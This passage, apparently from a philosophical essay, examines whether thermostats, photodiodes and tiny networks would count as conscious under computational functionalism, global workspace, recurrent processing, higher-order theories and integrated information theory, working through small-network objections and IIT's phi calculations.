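Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, grant that whether we call a voltage "1" or "a high C" is up to us. But they argue that the example works only because it involves a single sequence. A computer can go through many sequences, and what it would do if we intervened limits how we can correctly describe it. Unlike a label, a claim about how the system's parts affect one another can be wrong, since we might change one part and find that the predicted effect doesn't occur. Similarly, if 2.0 and 2.1 volts have the same effect on the next transistor, that is a physical reason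 to group them together, whatever we call them.

Kanai and Ma give a mathematical version of this. Let b(x, w) be the output that a system would give if it started in state x and received the series of inputs w. Two states x and y count as the same functional state when

∀w b(x, w) = b(y, w),

that is, when no series of inputs would ever reveal a difference between them. Consider two identical thermostats, one heating and one idle, in rooms at 20 degrees. The heater is on in one room and off in the other, so these are different functional states. Given the temperatures as inputs and the heater as output, the thermostat has exactly two functional states even if nobody has ever interpreted it.

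This test has the weakness Chalmers found in 1996 if it is applied only to a system's overall inputs and outputs. It can't distinguish a device that always outputs zero from one that checks for primes and then outputs zero. Kanai and Ma therefore extend the test to interventions on a system's internal parts, much as Chalmers had moved to states with parts. A rock fails the extended test because its states don't respond to interventions as the states of a mind would.

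Ma and Kanai concede that scientists still have to choose where a system's boundary lies, which variables to measure and which interventions to consider. They argue that experiments can show these choices, unlike labels, to be mistaken. This answers Lerchner well, but it doesn't solve the problem of Shagrir's devices, because both ways of dividing up their voltages give correct predictions. Kanai and Ma leave room for one system to have experience at more than one level of description, so they may have to accept two minds in such a device, as Chalmers would.

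Bishop has since sided with Lerchner. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) describe a gate that outputs 5 volts only when both inputs are at 5 volts. It computes AND if 5 volts means "true" and OR if 0 volts does. They infer that what a system computes always depends partly on an observer. But swapping the two labels everywhere leaves the pattern of causes the same, as it did when we turned the thermostat's table into an air conditioner's. Shagrir's circuit is a better example, because swapping labels doesn't turn one of its computations into the other. Bishop and Nasuto also note that fewer consistent readings remain as a system becomes more complex, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a rock can be read as running any program.

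Bishop and Nasuto reply to intrinsic computational functionalism that "the right causal organisation" is a type that many physical systems could share. Types are abstract, they argue, so a mapmaker still has to decide which systems belong to the type. But being a storm and being alive are also types, so the same argument would make storms and living things depend on a mapmaker, which Bishop and Nasuto don't believe. Their own theory ties consciousness to a kind of metabolic organisation, which they describe as a physical property that can be studied empirically. If scientists can discover which systems have that organisation, it isn't clear why they couldn't discover which systems have a particular causal organisation.

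They also restate Dancing with Pixies, with the premise that any physical system can implement any computation over a limited time "under appropriate interpretations". That premise is true if matching a single trace is enough, but Chalmers rejects that standard, as do Kanai and Ma. For the argument to work against them, Bishop still needs his 2002 claim that unused transitions can't matter.

### What a thermostat still runs

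Under the stricter account, it is false that every object implements every computation, so nobody can use that premise to conclude that rocks have minds like ours. It remains true that every object implements some computation. As Chalmers and Shagrir both point out, even a rock implements a machine with a single state, whose only rule is to stay in that state. If c₁ is that machine, then

∀s I(s, c₁).

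Every rock would therefore still have a mind if any computation were enough for one, but not if a mind required a particular complicated computation.

The thermostat easily passes the stricter test, so it does implement its six-entry table. Ma and Kanai discuss a bimetallic strip like the one inside it and agree that the strip's response to temperature is a fact about the strip itself, though they think it is too simple to be a candidate for experience because it doesn't have several variables that constrain one another. A defender of computational theories can therefore dismiss Searle's wall, but not the thermostat, by saying that it only seems to run a program under a contrived description.

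## Would very simple machines be conscious if leading functional theories were true?

A defender of computational theories of mind can reply that a thermostat runs a program, but the wrong one for consciousness. This reply is hard to challenge until someone specifies the right program. Psychologists and neuroscientists have proposed several candidates since the 1980s, and if we take them literally, devices with ten parts or fewer could run some of them. These devices would not need a contrived mapping like Putnam's, and they would pass Chalmers's strict test for implementing a computation, as the thermostat does.

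### From a small network to a thermostat

The philosopher Dan Lloyd looked for the basic ingredients of experience in connectionist networks, which consist of simple units that pass signals to one another. His examples included NETtalk, which learned to pronounce written English. In *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, Chalmers asked why Lloyd had stopped at networks. He argued that if five units can model consciousness, surely one unit would teach us something too, and so would a thermostat. Like a simple network, a thermostat takes an input, transforms it in one quick step and produces an output.

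Chalmers argued that the thermostat does well by Lloyd's own standards. Lloyd wanted the distinctions a system makes to match distinctions in our world, and a thermostat distinguishes hot from cold just as NETtalk distinguishes the sounds of English. Lloyd also cared about networks that hold several pieces of information in the same units at once, which a thermostat can't do. A network of two units, which Chalmers called a "superthermostat", probably could, but he doubted that experience requires it. He imagined a traumatised creature that had lost every distinction except hot and cold but could still feel them.

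Chalmers was partly teasing, but his serious point was that it is hard to find a requirement for consciousness that excludes very simple systems without also excluding animals. We can't require a conscious creature to report its experiences, because dogs and cats can't. Requiring it to think about its experiences also seems wrong, since a dog might see things without being able to think about its own seeing. When Chalmers considered how people see colours, the essential part seemed to be that the brain distinguishes the colours and uses the result to control behaviour, which a very simple system might also do.

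Lloyd himself thought NETtalk had no experience and was only a model of it. Chalmers found this even harder to believe than the claim that NETtalk was conscious. He thought a model of experience should explain why there is any experience, and that no network, however complicated, would do that. But someone can agree with him about this and still want to know which networks have experience.

### The small network argument

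In *Consciousness & the small network argument*, Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) used this worry to test scientific theories of consciousness. They argued that for each popular model, someone could build a tiny neural network that meets all the model's requirements but isn't conscious.

Suppose a theory implies that anything with a certain organisation F has experience. In the earlier notation, where E(s) is the experience of system s, this is

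∀s (F(s) → E(s) ≠ ∅).

If a theory says that one particular organisation is enough for consciousness, and a small network has that organisation but no experience, then the theory is false. Unlike Searle's stomach, the small network is a proposed counterexample to that specific claim.

If experience requires only that neurons send signals back and forth, two neurons connected to each other are enough, or three if the neurons must fire in synchrony. The neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg linked consciousness to resonance, in which a winning group of neurons and the neurons that feed it keep each other active. Herzog and colleagues counted seven neurons for this: three that compete, three that supply the input, and one that controls vigilance. Other theories tie consciousness to a loop between perception and action. For these theories, Herzog and colleagues gave the example of a thermostat, which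 they described as one neuron that senses the temperature connected to another that switches the heater.

Herzog and colleagues stated that these networks aren't conscious. They relied mostly on the intuition that one would not like to attribute consciousness to something so small, much as Searle had relied on intuition about whether thermostats have beliefs. It is hard to see how anyone could test this. Researchers know that anaesthetics remove experience because patients can report it afterwards, but a network of seven neurons can't report anything. A theorist can therefore deny that such networks lack consciousness, but most theorists share the intuition and so have to explain what the networks are missing.

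### What three leading theories require

According to global workspace theory, the mind contains many specialised modules that work in parallel and compete to get information into a shared workspace. Information becomes conscious when it enters the workspace, which broadcasts it back to the modules.

According to recurrent processing theory, signals from the eye first sweep forward through the visual areas of the brain without producing experience. Experience begins when later areas send signals back to earlier ones, so that the areas exchange information in loops.

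According to higher-order theories, a mental state such as seeing red is conscious only if the person also represents themselves as being in that state. Without this second representation, the person still processes the colour but doesn't consciously see it.

Much of the evidence for these theories comes from experiments on people who process the same thing consciously on one occasion and unconsciously on another. In a masking experiment, for example, a small arrow flashes on a screen just before a larger one that hides it. People don't consciously see the small arrow, but they still react faster when both arrows point the same way. Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, report that activity spreads more widely through the cortex when people do see the hidden picture, as we would expect if seeing the picture meant that it had reached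 a workspace.

### A workspace with ten units

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, worked out what workspace theory requires. They concluded that, if the theory is true, a system is conscious if and only if it meets four conditions:

1. It contains modules that process information in parallel.
2. The modules' representations compete to get through a bottleneck into a workspace. The result depends both on the modules (bottom-up attention) and on what is already in the workspace (top-down attention).
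3. The workspace maintains and manipulates these representations, partly to make them more coherent with one another and over time.
4. The workspace broadcasts the results back to enough of the modules.

They then described a network of five neurons that comes close to meeting these conditions. Two sensory neurons act as perceptual modules. Two more neurons form the workspace, one controlling what enters and the other processing it. The workspace sends its output back to the sensory neurons and to a fifth neuron, which moves a robotic limb. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought a few more neurons might be enough to meet the conditions completely.

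A fire detector with ten units shows how this could work. Four units are modules: a heat sensor, a smoke sensor, a fan switch and an alarm switch. Two gates let only the stronger sensor signal into the workspace, and a sensor reading below 3 on a scale of 0 to 10 can't compete for entry. Three workspace units stand for heat, smoke and fire. The last unit empties the workspace when both sensors read below 3.

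The workspace broadcasts its contents to all four modules. When it contains "heat", the fan starts and the smoke sensor adds 2 to any signal strong enough to compete, because smoke matters more in a hot room. When it contains "smoke", the fan also starts and the heat sensor adds 2 in the same way. If one signal enters while the workspace still contains the other, the workspace replaces both with "fire", and the alarm sounds.

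Suppose the heat sensor reads 5 and the smoke sensor reads 4, and neither reading changes.

| Moment | Workspace before | Heat signal | Smoke signal | Winner | Workspace after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty | 5 | 4 | Heat | Heat |
| 2 | Heat | 5 | 4 + 2 = 6 | Smoke | Fire |

The readings are the same at both moments, but a different signal enters the workspace because the workspace's state has changed. This is a very modest form of top-down attention. The workspace also stores the heat signal long enough to combine it with the smoke signal into one coherent interpretation.

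The four conditions don't specify how much a module must do or what makes something a representation. A single unit may not really be a module, or "fire" may be just a label we have put on a switch, but anyone who excludes the fire detector for these reasons has to add to the conditions.

### The thermostat fails most of these tests

The thermostat does much worse than the fire detector.

| Requirement | Fire detector | Thermostat |
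|---|---|---|
| Parallel modules | Heat and smoke sensors | One sensor |
| Competition to enter a workspace | The stronger signal wins, and the workspace affects their strengths | No competing signals |
| Maintaining and manipulating information | Remembers heat and combines it with smoke | Remembers whether it is heating, but combines nothing |
| Broadcast | To all four modules | To the heater only |

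In recurrent processing theory, the answer depends on what counts as recurrence. Signals in the thermostat travel in one direction, from the metal strip to the contact to the heater. But the magnet holds the contact in place between 19 and 21 degrees, so the contact's present position helps determine its next one. If that counts as recurrence, the thermostat has it. If recurrence requires separate parts to exchange signals, as the visual areas do, a single thermostat doesn't have it, but two connected thermostats would if each one's state changed the temperature at which the other switched.

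The thermostat also fails the higher-order test, because it doesn't represent its own states. We could add a unit that turns on whenever the thermostat registers cold, but whether that unit represents the thermostat *as registering cold* depends on what counts as a higher-order representation. Doerig and colleagues argue that this creates a dilemma for higher-order theorists. If any two-stage computation counts, very small programs are conscious. If only a thought of the kind people have counts, small programs are excluded, but we need to know what makes something a thought before we can apply the theory to anything other than people.

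They find a similar dilemma in sensorimotor theory, which explains experience by the way our sensations depend on our actions. To feel that a sponge is soft, for instance, is to be ready for it to give way when pressed. If any loop between sensing and acting counts, the thermostat is conscious, because it warms the room and then senses the warmth. If only something like human skill counts, the thermostat is not conscious, but it is unclear which other creatures have that skill.

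Searle's favourite example, the thermostat, is too simple to count as conscious under most leading functional theories, but a slightly more complex machine would count.

### Setting a minimum size

The most obvious reply is that ten units are too few. Suppose a workspace theorist adds a minimum number of units, N, and writes |s| for the number of units in system s. The theory becomes

∀s ((F(s) ∧ |s| ≥ N) → E(s) ≠ ∅).

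This rules out the fire detector if N is greater than 10, but the evidence doesn't show what N is. A person has about the same number of neurons whether or not they see the hidden arrow, so masking experiments are equally consistent with a minimum of eleven units and a minimum of a billion.

It also isn't clear why the number of neurons should matter. Herzog and colleagues imagined ten billion neurons in a row, each connected only to its neighbours, and saw no reason to think this row was closer to being conscious than a row of three. Similarly, a million neurons that all do the same thing accomplish no more than one does.

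Complexity sounds more promising than size. In 1998 Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed a measure that requires a cluster of neurons to interact strongly with one another, interact weakly with everything else, and have a large repertoire of states. Herzog and colleagues answered with nine neurons in three groups of three, with only weak connections between the groups. Each neuron's state consists of p bits, so it has 2ᵖ possible states. The three neurons in a group agree on one bit at a time by majority vote. The first vote takes 100 milliseconds, the second takes 50, the third 25, and so on. The total is

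100 + 50 + 25 + … + 200/2ᵖ = 200 (1 − 1/2ᵖ) milliseconds,

which is always less than 200. The neurons can therefore agree on as many bits as we like in a fifth of a second, and the repertoire can be as large as we like.

Real neurons would be too slow for this, because the eighth vote would take less than a millisecond, and a single nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond. But electronic parts are much faster, and a computational functionalist can't object to a network just for being electronic.

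People still appeal to complexity. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) considers several views about consciousness, including one on which a system is more likely to be conscious the richer and more interconnected its processing is, and no particular set of functions is essential. Chalmers had already objected that this sort of answer "slides over the problem". Life requires complexity too, but only because living things need it to adapt and reproduce. If consciousness requires complexity, the complexity should serve some function, and that function would be the real requirement.

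Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, avoid a single threshold by combining 37 indicators of consciousness into one probability. The indicators range from behaviour and attention to the regulation of a living body. A healthy human with all 37 scores 1.000. A fly scores 0.913, but the researchers made up the fly's indicator values to illustrate the method. They used a human and a thermostat to check that the model gave sensible answers, and it did. The thermostat result can't show that thermostats aren't conscious, because a model that rated them conscious would have failed the check. The method also needs a threshold of sorts for each indicator, because someone has to decide whether it is present. The fire detector, for example, has a kind of competition for attention, and someone has to decide whether it is enough to count.

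### Limiting the theory to people

Another reply is that workspace theory is a theory of which of a person's mental states are conscious, given that the person can be conscious at all, and was never meant to apply to fire detectors.

Perhaps broadcasting makes the difference between seeing and not seeing the arrow only in a brain that already has whatever else experience requires. Similarly, engaging a clutch makes the difference between moving and standing still only in a car that has a running engine, wheels and other necessary parts.

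Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, describes two ways of reading workspace theory, which she takes from the philosopher Jonathan Birch. The cautious reading is only that a global broadcast is sufficient for consciousness in healthy adult humans. If H(s) means that s is a healthy adult human, this gives us

∀s ((H(s) ∧ F(s)) → E(s) ≠ ∅).

On the ambitious reading, a workspace is evidence of consciousness in anything that has one. The fire detector is a problem only for this reading, because the narrower reading applies just to healthy adult humans.

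The cautious reading fits the experiments well, since they compare conscious and unconscious states in people. Some workspace theorists have also been cautious. Albantakis points out that when the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues published a simple neural model of a workspace in 1998, they said it was not an exhaustive description of a conscious workspace.

But a theory this cautious can't be used to determine whether a newborn, an octopus or a computer is conscious. It is also no longer a form of computational functionalism, which is a claim about every system, not just people. And it is compatible with Searle's view, since he could accept that broadcasting separates conscious from unconscious states in people, and add that it does so only because human brains have the right biology.

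Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*, assume that functionalism is true but argue that researchers must justify applying a theory to systems other than people. The theory should first predict what happens in people, and its supporters should then explain which features of human organisation have to stay the same when the material changes. Someone who did this for workspace theory might find that a bare workspace is enough for consciousness, or that it isn't. Nobody knows yet, which is a good reason not to call the fire detector conscious, but doesn't show that it lacks consciousness.

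### Requiring richer abilities

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call the tiny workspace case the "small model objection." They think that this objection and the one about extending the theory beyond humans come from the same suspicion, that consciousness has some further necessary condition X, which people meet and tiny networks don't. The critic must then say what X is and show that it is both intuitively plausible and well motivated by the science of consciousness.

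Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini care about this because they argue that, if workspace theory is true, language agents could easily be conscious. A language agent is a program that connects a language model to a memory, goals and plans, so that it can act over time. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider whether X might be the ability to represent things, to think, to act as an agent, or to have a point of view, and they argue that language agents could have all of these. But it isn't clear that a tiny network could think, be an agent or have a point of view, so some choices of X would exclude the small model but not language agents.

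This works only if we hold both systems to the same standard. On one account, having a point of view means being able to distinguish changes you cause from changes that come from outside. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that a language agent could do this by keeping a list of the changes it has made. But the fire detector could do it with an eleventh unit that recorded whether the fan was running, so that the heat sensor could allow for the cooling the fan should cause. If this is too crude to give the fire detector a point of view, a list of changes may be too crude as well.

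The same goes for thinking. By McCarthy's standard, the fire detector might well believe that there is a fire. We need a stricter standard for belief to rule that out, and the language agent then has to meet that standard too.

The way they chose their four conditions also can't show that those conditions are sufficient for consciousness. They imagined changing one thing about a conscious person and asked whether the person would stop being conscious. For instance, someone whose working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand would surely still be conscious, so a workspace doesn't need a small capacity. This is a good way to show that a condition is unnecessary. But the person in the thought experiment still has a human brain and all their other abilities, and these may be needed too. The fire detector meets the four conditions but lacks everything else the person has.

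Other theorists set more requirements for consciousness from the start. Aksyuk (2023), in *Consciousness is entailed by compositional learning of new causal structures*, links consciousness to fast learning in a brain that constantly predicts its own sensations. Suppose you see something red, hear something loud and recognise a car, all on your left. The brain predicted none of this, so it adds a single new cause, this particular loud red car, which would explain all of it. If the cause proves useful again, the brain keeps it. Otherwise the memory fades. The thermostat and the fire detector can't learn this way because their rules never change. But Aksyuk's mechanism needs only several layers of units and some spare ones to represent new causes, so a fairly small network might be able to do this.

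Small networks can often meet the extra requirements that theorists propose for consciousness. Herzog and colleagues point out that a small network can be given attention by connecting one extra input from a second group of neurons. Requiring reasoning doesn't help much either, since a basic calculator is better than most people at finding the square root of 2. Doerig and colleagues note that if a theorist does find an ingredient that small networks can't have, it may explain more about consciousness than the original theory did.

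Thorat and Chopra offer a less arbitrary way to make a theory more demanding. They think it is a mistake to identify consciousness with one useful operation, such as broadcasting, when a theory should also explain why red looks more like orange than like blue, why the world seems to surround us, why people judge that they did or didn't see something, and why they report that their experiences are private and hard to explain. The fire detector has almost none of these features. If a theory has to explain them in people anyway, requiring the organisation behind them isn't just a trick to exclude small networks.

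Thorat and Chopra don't say how much of this organisation a system needs to be conscious, though, and it would be easy to require too much. Requiring a system to wonder why its experiences seem private, for example, would presumably exclude mice. At the extreme, neurofunctionalism ties consciousness to functional roles so detailed that only a human brain can fill them. No small network could be conscious on that view, but neither could an octopus, and one of Putnam's main reasons for proposing functionalism was that octopuses can be in pain.

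### Accepting very simple minds

The remaining option is to agree that the small network is conscious, though only very slightly. Victor Lamme, who developed recurrent processing theory, has suggested something like this. A workspace theorist could say that the fire detector is slightly conscious and still deny that rocks or ordinary thermostats are, because they have no workspace.

Albantakis, who works on integrated information theory, argues that if a theory gives sufficient conditions for consciousness, there must be a smallest system that meets them, and anyone who accepts the theory should accept that this system is conscious. She thinks it is unscientific to add a minimum size or a biological requirement merely to avoid an uncomfortable result, when the addition explains nothing else.

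Albantakis is right that there must be a smallest conscious system, but it could still be large. If Thorat and Chopra's programme succeeded, that system might need millions of parts, and nobody would find the idea that it was conscious especially absurd. Her argument does rule out calling four conditions sufficient for consciousness and then denying that a device that meets all four is conscious.

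*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) makes this kind of commitment. Its theory requires the consequences of a system's own actions to build up inside it and shape what it does next, in a way that nothing else can take over. A thermostat fails because we could swap it for an identical one and the control of the room would continue without a break in a history that mattered to it. A bacterium or an engineered controller that met the conditions would have a minimal form of experience, without thought or humanlike suffering. The paper explicitly declines to add a complexity threshold just to exclude such cases. The theory therefore excludes the thermostat for a reason other than its size, although someone could still ask why a history of this kind should produce experience.

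Accepting that very simple systems are conscious also creates a problem about larger ones. Herzog and colleagues imagine two separate groups of three neurons, each with its own experience, and ask what happens when we connect them. There might be one mind, still two, or several new ones made up of different combinations of neurons. If ten units are enough for a workspace, a human brain, with its billions of neurons, may contain an enormous number of workspaces. Each would be conscious by the same four conditions, yet you seem to have only one stream of experience. A workspace theorist who accepts that the fire detector is conscious therefore needs a rule for deciding which of these overlapping systems count. Integrated information theory has such a rule, and its supporters openly accept that some very small systems are conscious.

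## Does integrated information theory make a photodiode conscious?

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has been developing integrated information theory (IIT) since 2004. Unlike workspace theorists, who start from what a brain does, he starts from what experience is like and asks how a physical system would have to be built to have it. Christof Koch, another neuroscientist, defended the theory in his 2012 book *Consciousness: Confessions of a Romantic Reductionist*. Searle reviewed the book in January 2013, and the argument that followed was partly about photodiodes, small electronic parts that respond to light.

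### The exchange of 2013

Searle's main objection was that information depends on observers and consciousness doesn't. He had made the same argument about syntax in 1990. In a passage quoted in the blog post *consciousness, information theory, and brain bugs* (2013), he argued that the mercury in a thermometer knows nothing about temperature. It expands and contracts, and we use it to gain information.

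Koch and Tononi replied in March, in a letter to The New York Review of Books titled "Can a Photodiode Be Conscious?" They agreed that experience doesn't depend on an observer, and that information in Shannon's sense does. But they said that integrated information is different, because it consists of differences that make a difference to the system itself. (Chalmers had used Bateson's phrase for his double-aspect principle, but he let the difference be to anything, such as a light bulb.)

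Searle had also written that consciousness can't be spread over the universe "like a thin veneer of jam", because there has to be a point where one person's consciousness ends and another's begins. Koch and Tononi answered that this idea is central to their theory, under which only "local maxima" of integrated information are conscious, so each American is conscious but the United States as a whole isn't.

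Despite the letter's title, only Searle discussed photodiodes, in his answer. He quoted a 2008 paper in which Tononi wrote that a binary photodiode "enjoys exactly 1 bit of consciousness", and said this looked like a reductio ad absurdum of any theory that implied it. He also quoted Koch's book, which calls IIT "an elaborate version of panpsychism" and describes protons as tiny integrated systems because each consists of three quarks. Koch and Tononi had objected only to "certain kinds" of panpsychism, so they weren't flatly contradicting the book, but Searle had good reason to read it as panpsychist.

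He then repeated that the information in a photodiode, a smartphone or a proton exists only for an observer. He said his deepest objection was that the theory is unmotivated. Even if someone could define integrated information without mentioning observers, he saw no reason why a system that has it should feel anything.

The three were due to continue the debate at a conference that July. According to The ASSC Forum's *Journal Club* (2013), Searle cancelled, and Gary Marcus of New York University took his place.

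### Measuring a whole against its parts

Tononi originally used the photodiode to show how little it has in common with us. Balduzzi and Tononi (2009), in *Qualia*, imagine you and a photodiode facing a screen that is either on or off. Both of you can detect which it is, but the photodiode distinguishes only those two alternatives, which is 1 bit, whereas you also distinguish the lit screen from a blue one, a checkerboard and every frame of every film.

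Information alone can't be enough for consciousness, or a digital camera would be far more conscious than a photodiode. A chip with a million photodiodes has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states. But each photodiode responds only to its own patch of light, so cutting the chip into a million pieces, one for each photodiode, wouldn't change how any of them responds. The theory therefore requires the information to be integrated.

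Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues set out the current version of the theory in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), which appeared in a journal in 2023. They think every experience must have five properties: it exists for the one who has it, is specific, is a single whole, has definite borders, and has a structure. They then look for a physical counterpart to each property. For instance, the counterpart of being a single whole is that the system would lose its causal powers if it were divided into parts.

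The calculation starts with a table that gives the probability of each next state for each present state. It covers every state someone could put the system into, including ones it never enters, much like Chalmers's strong conditionals. Everything outside the system stays fixed in its present state.

In one system, two switches, A and B, each copy the other's last position. In an ordinary photodiode, a detector, D, responds to light, and an output, O, copies the detector. This table compares the next states of the two systems while the light is on, with 1 for on and 0 for off.

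| Present state | Next state of A and B | Next state of D and O |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 10 |
| 01 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 01 | 11 |
| 11 | 11 | 11 |

Suppose the switches are in state 10. Their next state is certain to be 01, but if we had started them in a random state, the chance of 01 would have been only ¼. Write p(s′|s) for the probability that state s leads to s′, and p(s′) for the probability of s′ from a random start. The information that the pair has about its own next state is

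p(s′|s) × log₂ (p(s′|s) / p(s′)) = 1 × log₂ (1 / ¼) = 2.

The unit is the "ibit", a bit weighted by a probability.

To find out how much of this depends on the pair being connected, we cut a connection and replace its signal with a coin toss. If θ is the cut and p_θ the new probability, then

φ(θ) = p(s′|s) × log₂ (p(s′|s) / p_θ(s′|s)).

When a coin replaces B's signal to A, the chance of reaching 01 falls to ½, so φ is 1. When coins replace both signals, the chance falls to ¼, so φ is 2. The theory uses the cut with the smallest φ relative to the number of connections it could affect. Both cuts have a φ of 1 per connection, and in a tie the theory uses the cut with the larger φ. The same calculation for the pair's previous state gives the same answer, so φ for the pair is 2 ibits.

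The photodiode has a φ of zero. Its output has no effect on its detector, so cutting the connection in that direction changes nothing. The two probabilities in the formula are therefore equal, so their ratio is 1, and log₂ 1 = 0. Any system whose signals travel only forward has a φ of zero for the same reason, however large it is.

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* gives a φ of 1.74 for a larger version of the copying pair, a ring of six units in which each unit copies the one before it correctly about 98% of the time. With perfect copying, φ would be 2.

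### A photodiode that copies itself

*From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) describes a photodiode that contains the copying pair. Its detector receives two light signals and a third signal from a memory unit. The detector turns on if at least two of the three signals are on, and the memory unit copies the detector. When exactly one light signal is on, the detector turns on only if the memory unit is already on, so the two copy each other. According to the 2014 version of the theory, this photodiode is conscious and an ordinary one isn't.

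However, the device would be conscious only when exactly one of its two light signals is on. In darkness the detector stays off whatever the memory unit does, and when both signals are on, it turns on regardless. In both cases the memory unit makes no difference to the detector, so the formula above gives zero.

The photodiode would experience very little. Oizumi and his colleagues describe the experience as roughly "it is like this rather than not like this". Nothing in it would be about light, since a temperature sensor with the same wiring would have exactly the same experience. So they agree with Searle that a photodiode by itself knows nothing about what it detects. That is a reason to deny it intentionality, but Searle needed his further premise linking intentionality with experience to conclude that it has no experience. The example also shows how IIT differs from functionalism. Under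 functionalism, a thermostat's state counted as heating because of its links to a heater and a room, whereas under IIT only the links inside the system matter.

Searle quoted the 2008 paper accurately, but by 2014 the theory no longer assigned one bit to an ordinary photodiode, and its values of φ have kept changing. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) adds a requirement called differentiation, roughly that the system has real alternatives to the state it selects, and sets φ to the lowest of several quantities that include differentiation. According to *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026), a deterministic system can have no differentiation, because its selected state is certain. By that measure, the perfectly reliable pair of switches gets zero instead of 2, while a slightly unreliable pair could still score above zero. It would be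 odd if repairing a faulty switch could remove an experience. The theory has required feedback since 2014 despite these changes, so that requirement is a better guide to the theory than any particular value of φ.

The thermostat is a borderline case for integrated information theory (IIT), as it was for recurrent processing theory. Its signals travel in only one direction, so the thermostat as a whole has zero integrated information. But IIT 4.0 allows a single unit to be conscious by itself, so the contact might have a tiny experience at 20 degrees, when the magnet is holding it in place, and none at 15 or 25.

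That assumes the contact is a single unit. It consists of a vast number of atoms, and the theory requires us to consider every way of grouping them into units and use the one that gives the highest φ. Nobody has done this for a real thermostat or photodiode, and all the results above are for idealised diagrams.

### The same function with different wiring

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* also describes three circuits that could run a tollgate. Each has three units, opens the gate after counting eight coins, and goes through eight internal states in the same order. But φ is 2 for the first two circuits and 0 for the third, in which one unit affects the other two but they don't affect it.

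The first two circuits also differ in a second quantity, Φ. While φ determines whether a system is a single whole, Φ measures how much experience it has. To calculate Φ, we find what each part of the system, and each combination of parts, contributes to the system's causes and effects, then add up the φ values of these contributions and of the overlaps between them. The first circuit has a Φ of 21.01 and the second has a Φ of 3.64.

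A functionalist who looks only at inputs, outputs and the order of the overall states can't tell the three circuits apart. Chalmers could, because his stricter account of implementation also covers a system's parts. But IIT differs from Chalmers on digital computers. As Kanai and Ma report, Findlay and colleagues argued in 2024 that, according to IIT, an ordinary computer can simulate another circuit perfectly without having that circuit's experience, because the computer's physical parts don't affect one another in the way that the simulated parts do. On this view, a computer running a perfect simulation of your brain would experience nothing, or nothing much like what you experience, even though it would produce the same reports of experience as you.

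IIT is therefore incompatible with computational functionalism. To conclude that a photodiode is conscious, Searle needs the premise that integrated causal power is enough for a mind. He can't draw that conclusion from the premise that the right computation is enough. In this respect Koch and Tononi are closer to Searle than to most of his other opponents, because he also thought that consciousness depends on what a brain can cause and that a simulation of a brain needn't be conscious.

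Critics have turned the tollgate result into an objection called the unfolding argument. For any system with feedback, someone could in principle build a system without it that behaves the same way. If the first is conscious and the second isn't, no behavioural experiment could reveal the difference, so the critics conclude that feedback can't be needed to explain any data about consciousness. Albantakis replies that the critics ignore some of the evidence, because healthy adults know from their own case that their reports of experience are accurate, while the substitute system would have no experience to check its reports against. That is a fair reason to start from human reports, but it doesn't help anyone check whether the theory is right about a photodiode.

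### Heaps, rocks and protons

Under IIT, a rule called exclusion prevents every integrated system from being conscious. Where possible systems overlap, only the one with the highest φ is conscious. In one example in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, a network of six units has a φ of 0.15, but four of those units alone have a φ of 0.27. The four-unit system is therefore conscious, while the whole network is not, even though it is integrated to some extent.

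The same rule should exclude a heap of sand. The grains barely affect one another, so a cut through the heap does much less damage than a cut through a grain. Friends talking at a table affect one another, but far less than the neurons in each of their heads do. Exclusion also provides a way to choose among the overlapping systems in one brain, which a workspace theorist lacked in the previous section. Strangely, though, it also implies that if someone connected two brains until the pair had a higher φ than either brain, the two people's separate experiences would vanish.

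A heap may still contain conscious parts. Koch's remark about quarks suggests that every proton in it has a trace of experience, so experience would exist nearly everywhere, though almost no large object would be conscious. That is close to the ordinary panpsychist view of a rock, and Searle was right to call the theory a version of panpsychism. If he thought it made the rock itself conscious, however, he was mistaken. The theory certainly doesn't imply that the rock has a mind like ours, whereas Putnam's theorem seemed to imply that it does.

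It is less certain that a rock has no experience of its own under the theory. The number of possible cuts and groupings grows so fast with the number of units that researchers can do the full calculation only for a few. The atoms in a crystal form a regular lattice in which neighbours affect one another, and some lattices have very high integrated information. Supporters of the theory can reply that atoms jostle at random and that many different causes lead to the same effect, both of which tend to keep conscious systems small. This reply is plausible but not backed by a calculation. The 2023 paper itself raises the question of whether the assumption that the world consists of separate units with a finite number of states is compatible with current physics.

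If the theory's quantities are well defined, Searle's objection that computation depends on an observer fails against it. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 on a switch's positions doesn't change φ, the theory's measure of integrated information. A conscious system's borders are the ones that give the highest φ, so observers don't choose them either.

Searle's question about why such a system should feel anything is harder to answer. Albantakis and colleagues propose that an experience is identical to a certain structure of causes and effects. They argue that their physical conditions are sufficient for consciousness because the five properties they start from are the only ones that every experience must have. But someone can accept that all five describe experience and still doubt that the physical conditions capture them. For example, "existing for itself" sounds like a description of a subject,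 but its physical counterpart is only having causes and effects within itself, and two switches that copy each other meet that condition. Albantakis and colleagues call the step from the properties to the physical conditions an inference to a good explanation, so support for it has to come from what it explains.

### Aaronson's grid

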